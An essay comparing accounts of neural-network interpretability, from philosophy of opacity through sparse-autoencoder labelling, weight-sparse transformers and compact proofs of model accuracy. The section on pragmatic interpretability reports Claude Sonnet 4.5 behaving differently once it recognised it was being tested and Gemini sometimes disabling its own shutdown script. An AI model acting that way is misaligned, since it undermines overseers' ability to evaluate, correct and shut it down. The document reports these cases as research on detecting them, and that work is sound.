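Philosophers of science made similar arguments before anyone tried to reverse engineer neural networks. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that matter for knowing whether to trust the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible for the agent to know them all. Which elements are relevant can also vary between agents, since one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down.

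Because the definition includes a time, opacity can disappear without any change in the process. Humphreys discusses equations that scientists can only solve numerically, such as those for a double pendulum. Two critics, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, had argued that if mathematicians invented functions that solved such equations, the relation between the model and the world would stay the same. Humphreys replied that this relation would change because the opacity would disappear. Similarly, when Nguyen reordered the rows of the multiplication network's table, the weights stayed the same, but a reader who knew about discrete logarithms could now see what they were doing.

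Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, apply Humphreys's idea to deep neural networks, which are opaque because nobody can follow all their calculations in a reasonable time. But speed and size can't be the whole problem, since researchers could look up every weight of a small modular-addition network and still not understand it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and produces a mountain of tape. Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. A reader needs to be able to use the elements as well as know them.

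Ability is central to the account in de Regt (2019), *From Explanation to Understanding*. A theory is intelligible to scientists if it has qualities that help them use it, and which qualities help depends on their skills and background knowledge. De Regt offers a test to make this less subjective. A theory is intelligible to a group of scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Passing this test is sufficient, but there may be other ways to show intelligibility.

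The test also applies to networks. A reader who understands the pizza account can immediately predict that a network with a single circle will perform poorly when its two inputs are nearly opposite, while someone who has only the list of weights would have to run the network to find out.

De Regt's main example is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed escaped from things as they burned. Their chemistry was mostly about the qualities of substances, and phlogiston suited it well. They could use it to explain burning, breathing and the common properties of metals, and Lavoisier's oxygen theory couldn't explain the last of these. Metals gain weight when they oxidize, which is hard to explain if they are losing phlogiston, but this mattered less to chemists who weren't focused on quantities. So a theory can be intelligible to its users even if it is false.

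The standard can also change. In the 1920s Erwin Schrödinger complained that nobody could visualise matrix mechanics, an early form of quantum theory, and said that people can't understand what they can't picture in space and time. Werner Heisenberg disagreed, and physics students now learn to work with matrices early on. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, use a criterion that allows the set of intelligible theories to change over time. AI may speed up such changes. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, argues that AI can increase people's understanding when they use it to improve their own skills.

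De Regt holds that understanding requires an explanation that is intelligible, fits the evidence and is consistent. A review of his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that just-so stories seem able to meet all these conditions. One such story is that a modular-addition network adds digits and carries. Interpretability researchers are better placed than most scientists to test for faithfulness, a condition de Regt's account lacks, because they can compare each step of a story with the network's activations.

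Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, attacks the relational view more directly. Accounts that follow Humphreys trace opacity to the agent's limitations, such as a lack of technical skill. Alvarado argues that some opacity, particularly in simulations and machine learning, doesn't arise from those limitations. If so, we shouldn't expect a better vocabulary to remove it. A defender of the relational view could accept this and say that some mechanisms are illegible to every reader. But then the mechanism alone would explain the illegibility, and calling legibility a relation would add little.

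### Definitions with the reader built in

Some recent papers define interpretability in terms of the reader. *GFGE* (2026) defines a model's interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the structures or mechanisms relevant to a question. It defines the interpretability of an explanation separately, by how well the recipient understands it. The two can differ when a specialist understands a network but explains it badly.

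*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives a more mathematical definition, based on a translation between the model's terms and the user's. A model is interpretable to a user if running the model and translating its output always gives the same result as translating the input and letting the user work out the answer. For example, suppose a model multiplies two nonzero numbers modulo 5, and its user can only add modulo 4. The user receives the numbers' discrete logarithms and adds them, and the sum is always the discrete logarithm of the model's output.

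*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) similarly requires the predictions of the user's mental model to match the model's translated outputs. Such a requirement alone is too weak for mechanistic interpretability because it only compares results, so the story about carrying digits would satisfy it.

*Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models* (Colombini, Bonchi and colleagues, 2025) defines an observer by the translations they allow and the complexity score they give each type of building block. A model's complexity is the sum of its blocks' scores. One model explains another for an observer if its outputs are close enough to the other's and it is no more complex than the other by that observer's scores.

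Colombini and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. One of their models was a plain network with 7,850 parameters and 10 nonlinear steps. Another looked for 170 small patches cut from the training images, and had 1,710 parameters and 180 nonlinear steps. The patch model is more than four times simpler to an observer who counts parameters, but 18 times more complex to one who counts nonlinear steps. It was also more accurate, at 95.3% against 91.8%. So the ranking can depend on the observer, but both observers here are just ways of counting, and the study didn't test whether any person understood either model.

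Real readers also have limited time and memory. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines interpretability for a user with a vocabulary, a meaning for each word in it and a limit on how much they can compute. Each word must have the same meaning for the user as it has in the model, the model's output must depend only on concepts that the user has, and the rules must be short enough to reason about. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the last requirement even if every condition is clear. A language model's arithmetic neurons have the same problem, because each neuron's rule is easy to read but there are too many rules to reason about together.

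Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, say that opacity varies with the observer's sophistication, but they score the interpretability of machine learning methods on a single scale for all observers. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, gets 5 out of 5, and decision trees, which are basically flow charts of questions, get 4. Those scores may be right for a physicist, but most people would surely find the flow chart easier to understand.

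By contrast, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes interpretability as primarily a feature of a model's form, independent of anyone's knowledge of the subject. It compares interpretability to description length, but this supports its view less than it seems to, because a description has to be in some language.

### What a change of language costs

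One neuron in a modular-addition network effectively gives a weight to each of the 113 possible values of an input. At 32 bits per weight, a table of these weights takes 3,616 bits. If the weights form a wave, a reader who knows the cosine needs only the wave's frequency, amplitude and phase. The frequency takes 6 bits, since there are 56 possible frequencies, and the amplitude and phase take 32 bits each, for a total of 70 bits.

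A description in a language without the cosine has to include a definition of it, but only once. If the definition takes 2,000 bits, the description of a single neuron comes to 2,070 bits, which is still shorter than the table. If each of the 433 neurons that Nanda and colleagues could describe with one frequency needs one cosine wave, the definition, shared among them, adds less than 5 bits per neuron.

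A wave can be defined without mentioning angles, because each value equals the previous value times a fixed number, minus the value before that. For the first wave in the modulus-7 example, the fixed number is 1.247 and the first two values are 1 and 0.623. The third is 1.247 × 0.623 − 1 = −0.22, and the same rule gives −0.90 for the fourth. A reader who can only multiply and subtract can therefore store any wave as three numbers, or 96 bits, plus this rule.

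The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently in the 1960s, makes the point general. Call a language universal if it can express any computation. For any two universal languages A and B, and any object x,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where K is the length of the shortest exact description and c is the length of a program in A that translates from B. The important thing is that c doesn't depend on x. A small modular-addition transformer has more than 200,000 weights, which take over 6 million bits as a table, so a few thousand bits for a translator hardly matter. This limits how much can depend on the reader's language. If a large network has a very short description in one ordinary language, it has a fairly short one in every other.

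The limit is much weaker for small objects. A translator between two complete programming languages can easily be longer than the 3,616-bit table for one neuron. The theorem then allows the table to have a short description in one language but not in the other.

The 70-bit figure also depends on how precisely the description has to match the weights. Real weights only roughly follow a wave. If the wave accounts for 99% of their variation, the leftovers are typically a tenth the size of the weights, and storing them to the same precision saves only about 3.3 bits per weight. An exact description, with the wave and all 113 corrections, would take around 3,300 bits. Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from deciding that the leftovers don't matter. That was sensible in Nanda's network, whose logits improved without the leftovers, but it is still a judgement about what the reader wants to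 know.

The theorem also does not account for time or memory. The shortest exact description of a small network may well be the program that trained it and its random starting numbers. Anyone with the right computer could run the program and recover every weight without learning anything about cosines. Likewise, a reader who generates waves by multiplying and subtracting has a short description, but may not notice that the network is adding angles. For a person, the translator is a course in trigonometry, which is better measured by the months it takes than by its length in bits.

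### Edge detectors and frequency filters

Neuroscientists had a similar disagreement about cells in the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface where signals from the eyes first arrive. From 1959 onwards, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in cats and found that many responded to a bar or an edge at a particular angle. "Edge detector" became a common description, which readers can understand without mathematics. In the late 1960s, Fergus Campbell and John Robson proposed instead that the visual system analyses images by spatial frequency, or how finely light and dark stripes alternate. In this vocabulary, a cell is a filter for stripes of a certain fineness and angle.

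The two descriptions often make the same predictions, because a stripe has edges, but they make different predictions for a checkerboard. Its edges run vertically and horizontally, while the strongest waves in its Fourier transform are at 45 degrees to the edges. In 1979 Russell De Valois, Karen De Valois and William Yund used checkerboards to test cells in cats and monkeys. A cell that detects vertical edges should respond best to an upright board, whereas one that filters for vertical stripes should respond best when the board is turned by 45 degrees. The cells' responses matched the filter prediction. A year later, Duane Albrecht, Russell De Valois and Lisa Thorell reported that cells were also more selective about the fineness of stripes than about the width of a single bar.

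The frequency vocabulary didn't fit the cells perfectly, though. Each cell responds to only a small patch of the image, while a Fourier wave goes on forever. Also in 1980, Stjepan Marčelja proposed describing the cells with Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out on both sides. When only a cycle or two is visible, a Gabor function looks a lot like a bar with a dark border.

This precedent supports the relational view in one respect, because researchers' concepts affected what they looked for. Those who thought in terms of edges had little reason to show a cell a tilted checkerboard. But the vocabularies led to different predictions, and the cells' responses matched one set better than the other.

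### The reader who has memorised the weights

If legibility depends only on the reader, it seems too easy to achieve. A reader could memorise every weight of a network, or use a language in which the word "Bob" means that exact list of weights. Any network, however chaotic, could be given a one-word description in this way. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* partly accepts this, since in its framework every function can be interpretable, although not every user will find it easy to understand.

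The usual reply is that a vocabulary must be useful beyond the one network. "Bob" takes 3,616 bits to define for a single neuron's table and doesn't shorten the description of the next neuron. The cosine saves more bits across hundreds of neurons than it takes to define, and people already used it to describe tides and sound. The memoriser also fails de Regt's test. They can calculate any output, given enough time, but they would have to work through the calculation to say what would happen if the network lost one of its circles.

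I find this reply convincing against "Bob", but it doesn't give a sharp boundary. McCracken and colleagues invented approximate cosets to describe networks for modular addition. The concept covers a family of networks, so it is far more useful than a name for one of them, but it may have no use outside that family. Whether it is worth learning depends on how many such networks the reader expects to encounter, and so on the reader's purposes.

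### Concepts that many learners share

Another objection is that some concepts may be independent of the reader. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a physical system have no noticeable effect on anything far away, and a short summary captures what does. For a gas in a sealed box, the summary is roughly its volume, temperature and pressure, and the paths of individual molecules hardly matter. Wentworth expects very different learners to find the same summaries, because those are the ones that help with prediction. If he is right, a mechanism built from such concepts should be legible to almost any capable reader.

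A defender of the relational view can accept this. It would explain why readers' vocabularies overlap, and the overlap would still be a fact about readers. But the view would matter much less in practice, because if every capable reader ended up with the same concepts, there would be little point in asking "legible to whom?" Ayonrinde and Jaburi's hope that people can understand everything important in a network would also be much more plausible.

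The evidence from modular arithmetic is mixed. Networks that start from different random weights repeatedly learn waves, and for some group tasks there is a proof that training finds irreps. But the waves' frequencies differ between networks, and many of the transformers Zhong and colleagues trained didn't learn circles. These networks also have similar designs and identical tasks, so their agreement is weak evidence that learners that differ more would also agree.

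People differ more as learners, and they add by carrying digits rather than by using waves. This is probably because they can hold only a few symbols in mind at once, whereas a network can easily multiply long lists of numbers. Two learners could therefore agree completely on what a number is and still be unable to understand each other's arithmetic. This doesn't refute Wentworth's hypothesis, which is mainly about summaries of the world rather than methods of calculation.

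## The view that explanations should be intuitive and useful to people

Many researchers think that explanations of a neural network should use terms people already know, even if the network calculates in ways people never would. Their main reason is that people have to decide whether to trust, correct or use an AI system, and an explanation that none of them can follow can't help them decide.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, these patients might have received less care. A doctor who reads "asthma lowers the risk" can tell that something is wrong, but would have little chance of noticing the problem in a more exact account written in unfamiliar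 mathematics.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, applies the argument to AI in general. He points out that the law requires explanations for some decisions, such as those on mortgages, so lenders can't use systems that nobody can explain. He considers it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about the workings of much more powerful systems.

This argument only requires an explanation to be intuitive to someone with the authority to act on it. Airline passengers, for example, don't need to understand a jet engine, provided that an engineer who does can ground the plane. The person who acts on the explanation may have years of training, but rarely in representation theory. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of a general practitioner who uses an AI system for diagnosis, and it describes natural language as the most interpretable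 medium available.

### From simulatability to tests with people

Lipton tried to define what people mean when they call a model transparent. In the strictest sense, simulatability, a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. A weaker sense, decomposability, requires only that each part has an intuitive explanation. The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied has more than 200,000 weights, so nobody could simulate it by hand, but anyone with a calculator could simulate their formula with five cosines.

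Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton notes that a deep decision tree or a long list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability has a different weakness, because an intuitive explanation of one part can still mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age as a feature.

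In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed that researchers test claims of interpretability on people. In the most demanding tests, experts use explanations in their real work, such as diagnosing patients. In less demanding ones, lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation. The least demanding tests involve no people and measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought these were most appropriate when earlier tests with people had validated the stand-in.

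### How researchers label features and score the labels

A sparse autoencoder can split a language model's activations into millions of features, far more than people can examine one by one. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated a similar task by having GPT-4 write a short description of each neuron in another model. GPT-4 then tested each description by trying to predict the neuron's activations from it. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), this system and Delphi, from the research group EleutherAI, dominate current practice. Delphi costs about 150 times less to run.

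In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe how Delphi works. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then showed a second model 40 short extracts in which it was active, with the relevant words marked, and asked for a description. One feature was active on phrases such as "go back to", "retreat" and "regression". The second model described these as words for movement or change that often indicate a return or reversal.

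The last step is to score the label. A language model reads the label, without seeing the feature's activations, and does one of the tasks below. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted the texts and compared those ratings with the scores.

| Method | What the scorer has to do | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how active the feature is at every token | 0.60 |
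| Detection | Decide whether the feature is active anywhere in an extract | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature | 0.69 |

The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Suppose the feature for returning has activations of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 8 on the words "She had to go back". A scorer given the right label might predict 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, which gives a correlation of 0.97. Given the wrong label "female pronouns", it might predict 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of −0.32.

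This is essentially the prediction task that Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested for lay people, but done by a language model instead of people. Using a model makes it possible to score millions of labels, but a model has a far larger conceptual vocabulary than any one person, so a label can score well and mean nothing to most people. In an example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), an existing label described a feature as instructions for web development, but texts written to match that label didn't activate the feature at all. A better label named the Dart programming language and two of its objects, which is far more precise but useful only to a reader who knows Dart.

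### What the scores are worth

Labels do carry information. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested labels for 49 features of the small language model GPT-2 on ordinary passages of text. The average simulation score was 0.33 with the right labels and 0.01 when Chen shuffled them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports higher average simulation scores for another small model, between 0.57 and 0.71 depending on the collection of texts. Average detection scores in that study were between 0.66 and 0.69, where guessing would give 0.5.

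But a high score doesn't always require a good label, or any label. Chen examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. In 91% of the extracts in which a feature was active, its strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was right 98% of the time, averaged over positive and negative examples. The language models that read the labels were right 84% of the time. Chen had to reconstruct some of the marks, and the rule's accuracy fell to 88% under a less favourable assumption about them. The language models showed little sign of using this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer, but the test still can't show that they relied on the labels.

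The scores are also unstable. When van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features with a new random sample of texts, the ten features with the best simulation scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. In one of their two models, the choice of sample accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the design of the sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Fuzzing had agreed best with people's ratings in the earlier study, but it was unreliable under every change they tried, even rewording the label. If a researcher uses a single set of scores to choose between two autoencoders, the difference in scores may therefore mostly reflect which texts were sampled.

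Few studies check their explanations with human readers. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to each judge the labels of about a hundred features in Google's Gemma 2, then used a classifier to extend the judgments to the rest of the 16,384 features studied. By this method, 45% to 51% of the features had good labels, and most of the others were active on texts with no pattern that the experts could find. These percentages are rough, because the classifier often disagreed with a more careful set of 233 judgments that the researchers compiled. In that set, a method that relied on scores alone classed 58% of the incoherent features as well explained.

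One of the experts also found an arbitrary boundary between two accurately labeled features, a problem that no score for a single label could reveal. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature.

### Structure without a name

The main objection to this standard is that it favours whatever already has a name. The modular-addition network, for example, uses waves of several frequencies, including 14 and 35. If a wave of frequency 14 starts at its peak, its next peaks are at 8, 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48, which fit the label "multiples of 8", but later peaks are at 65, 73, 81 and so on, which do not. A wave of frequency 35 has its first peaks near 3, 6, 10, 13, 16 and 19, a pattern with no everyday name. The two waves play the same role in the network, but a reader who relied on everyday labels would give the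 first a slightly wrong name and might dismiss the second as noise.

Something similar happens in language models. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that is active on the word "Hates" in film titles. An existing label had described it as a feature for third-person singular verbs, replacing an odd, narrow trigger with a familiar category from grammar. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it, so it would look meaningless in a test based only on those texts. Kim and colleagues concede that some of the features their experts called incoherent may be of this kind.

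Defenders of intuitive explanations can reply that a low score leaves the feature in place and shows that people don't yet understand it, which is what someone deciding whether to trust a system needs to know. Researchers can also improve the labels. Paulo and colleagues developed a score for labels that describe a feature's effect on the output, and features with poor fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on it. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free text with a small structured language. The resulting labels were as accurate as ordinary ones but shorter and more consistent, and in user studies they helped people form an accurate idea of what a feature does.

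Ordinary words also let outsiders check a system's reasons. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses labelled features to detect text written by AI, so that people can see what a verdict depends on. This reply is strongest when the important features correspond to things people can name. It is weakest for the waves, because "multiples of 8" doesn't help someone who wants to know why the network gets a sum wrong. A defender of the view then has to let readers learn new words, so the standard no longer depends on what they find intuitive today.

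### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also change the network instead of the reader's vocabulary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI by training small language models on Python code with nearly all their weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated calculations, and a person can trace each connection.

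To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do the task when they froze every other part at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

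One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. Any programmer could follow this explanation, and it is faithful because it describes the steps the network actually performs.

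In a second task, the network has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It does so by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the network did make mistakes on long lists, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. The label "nesting depth" would be intuitive for this signal, but it leaves out the averaging, so nobody could have predicted the mistakes from it.

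Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable systems. The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also accept that a small circuit isn't necessarily understandable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in an ordinary network.

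A readable network is of limited use to someone who has to make decisions about a different, unreadable one. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with translations between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second experiment of this kind had a weaker effect, and they describe these results as preliminary.

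### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

A few weeks after the paper on sparse models, Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from complete reverse engineering. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports the view that the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead". The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal. In one task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it.

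The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mainly trying to make them reproduce activations more exactly. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it was never clear how useful a given improvement was. Practical tasks were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

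The post's main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared to misbehave in 0% of safety tests but often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that corresponded to being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed a rough name for that direction but no account of how the model computes it. In another case, Google's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation is very intuitive and passed a test, but it doesn't involve the model's weights.

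Pragmatists therefore want something slightly different from intuitiveness. They would accept or reject a method based on whether it did better on a task that matters, regardless of how complex, elegant or readable it was.

Leo Gao defended the other side in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also in December 2025. Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, each a small and possibly misleading clue. Full understanding would be more like using a proper debugger, which can reveal wrong assumptions the programmer didn't notice making. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, so researchers who don't understand why a safety method works won't be able to tell when it is about to fail.

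Gao agrees that research needs measurable feedback, but thinks ambitious work can provide its own. For example, researchers can replace a network's real activations with ones predicted from an explanation and see how much worse the network performs. This test is similar to the simulation score but stricter, because a label's predictions have to be good enough to run the network on. Gao admits that every existing method scores exactly zero by the strictest measures.

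A commenter on the post objected that people can't completely understand AI systems, because the systems contain too much detail for anyone to hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't help much, since the person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that makes the answer wrong. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants explanations to be both complete and intuitive, but less of a problem for Gao's more modest hope that small, well-understood networks will reveal patterns that recur in large ones.

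Critics of the pragmatic side worry that it will crowd out other research. One commenter on Nanda's post argued that nobody could have judged Newton's or Darwin's work by its expected applications. According to the post, some researchers should follow their curiosity, but too many already do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that when interpretability has to compete on tasks with simpler methods that never look inside the model, only the work that wins the comparison survives, whether or not it helps anyone understand more.

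*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, another response from December 2025, proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, with the information passing through a short list of concepts that people can read. Developers could reward the assistant according to how well people perform with its answers, which would turn Doshi-Velez and Kim's test into a training goal. However, people may perform well with an answer that sounds right but is wrong. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises this problem for tools that translate activations into sentences. Such a tool can produce a sentence about something the activations don't represent, and the reader can't trace the sentence back to the activations.

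## The view that an explanation should be compact and exact, whoever can read it

A label such as "multiples of 8" can be easy to read but wrong about the network. Some researchers therefore judge an explanation by what a reader can deduce from it, how accurately, and with how much computation, rather than by whether anyone finds it easy to follow. The reader can be a person or a computer program.

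### Proofs that are shorter than checking every input

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and the networks got 99.92% of all sequences right on average. Anyone can establish that accuracy by running all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) sequences. Gross and colleagues wanted to use what they knew about the mechanism to guarantee as high an accuracy as they could with less computation.

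Attention takes a weighted average over the four numbers, and raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 50, 49, 30, 10, the number 50 gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets almost all the rest. The network then copies whatever it attends to, so 50 gets the highest logit.

To turn an explanation into a guarantee about a network's accuracy, researchers write a program called a verifier. In the general form that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) sets out, the verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A separate proof shows that the verifier never overstates the accuracy of any network of that design. An explanation is good if the bound is close to the real accuracy and the verifier needs little computation. Both conditions are needed because a verifier could quickly return zero every time,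 which is useless, or slowly compute the exact accuracy by running the network on every sequence.

The verifier has to assume that any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover does as much harm as possible. The table gives average results for four verifiers.

| What the verifier checks | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
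| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Groups of such sequences | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same groups, without one trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second row needs less computation because of the averaging. If a network is right on simple sequences, made of the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. Checking only the simple sequences takes about four million times less computation and loses less than five points. For the third row, the verifier also relies on attention rising steadily with the size of a number. It groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for that group.

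The trick that separates the last two rows shows how much a small piece of understanding can improve a guarantee. Suppose two parts of the network both affect the right answer's lead, and both depend on the same number y. One part adds 5 when y is 0 and −5 when y is 1. The other adds −4 and 6. The lead is 1 in either case, so the network is right. A verifier that takes the worst value of each part separately gets −5 − 4 = −9, although y can't be 0 and 1 at once. Gross and colleagues knew from the mechanism which parts barely vary with one of their inputs. That let them move the shared dependence on y into a single term before looking for the worst case, which doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

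They ran 102 such strategies on every network. To measure how much understanding each strategy used, they counted the numbers that someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely, with a smaller count meaning more understanding. Checking every sequence leaves about a billion of these numbers, the verifier in the second row leaves about 16,000, and the verifiers that need the least computation leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs therefore went with more understanding. The guarantees also depended on how faithful a strategy was to the network. Several strategies treat the attention scores as a single pattern that depends only on a number's size, and networks whose scores were closer to that pattern got better guarantees from proofs of the same length. The clearest of these trends accounted for 41% of the variation.

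But the researchers had mostly understood the mechanism before they wrote the proofs, by looking at plots of the weights in the usual way. They concede that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight. Others have since used compact proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine permutations.

The method also has trouble with noise. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each with one main pattern and a little noise. If the verifier assumes the worst about the noise at every multiplication, the bound on the error grows until the guarantee is useless, even though the real error stays small. The guarantee for the integral in the modular-addition network was also loose. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable explanation of why random errors don't build up. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behavior instead of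 worst-case guarantees.

### Estimates deduced from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to produce mechanistic estimates of a trained network's loss. *AlgZoo*, which ARC published in January 2026, describes an explanation of a network as such an estimate. The estimate must be deduced from the network's structure, not inferred from a sample of inputs, but unlike a proof, it is allowed to be wrong.

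The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives an example in *Competing with sampling* that shows how strict this rule is. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Someone estimating by sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator may correct its total only for those hundred inputs, because there is no known reason why the other inputs should behave the same way. If the output really is always 1, ARC expects that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator can't apply the pattern to the other inputs until that explanation is found.

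One of the two ways ARC grades estimates is to compare their squared error with the computation used. Random sampling is hard to beat on this measure, because 10,000 random inputs are enough to measure an accuracy of 95% to within about 0.2 points, whatever the mechanism is. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling for any given amount of computation.

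The other way, surprise accounting, measures in bits how surprising the network's accuracy still is to someone who has the explanation. Any check with a surprising result adds to the total. A check that could equally well have gone either way adds 1 bit, and finding that two numbers agree to 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹) adds 11 bits. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total does not exceed the bits of selection that training applied to its weights.

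### A network with ten weights

The smallest network that ARC works through has two neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to give the position of the second largest, which is the smaller of the two.

An idealised version is easy to follow. After both numbers have gone in, one neuron holds ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the other holds ReLU(x₀ − x₁). If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the network picks the first position. If they are 5 and 3, the neurons hold 0 and 2, and the network picks the second. This version is always right, and its hidden weights are all 1 or −1.

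The trained weights have the same signs as the ideal ones (after a rescaling that doesn't change what the network does), but slightly different sizes. The difference between the two logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and change whenever a neuron switches on or off. These switches divide the plane of input pairs into six wedges that meet at the origin. In the four wedges away from the diagonal x₀ = x₁, checking which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the network is right. In the other two, which contain the diagonal, a₀ and a₁ must be almost equal for the network to be right, and they agree to about 1 part in 2,048.

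The error rate follows from this by geometry. A mismatch of 1 part in 2,048 tilts the network's dividing line away from the diagonal by 1/4,096 of a radian. This happens in both wedges, so the network is wrong over a total angle of 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians and the test inputs favour no direction, so the share of wrong answers is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Someone who relied on random inputs would need tens of thousands of them to see the error.

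| Check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of ten weights, and whether each of four weights is above or below 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 bits |
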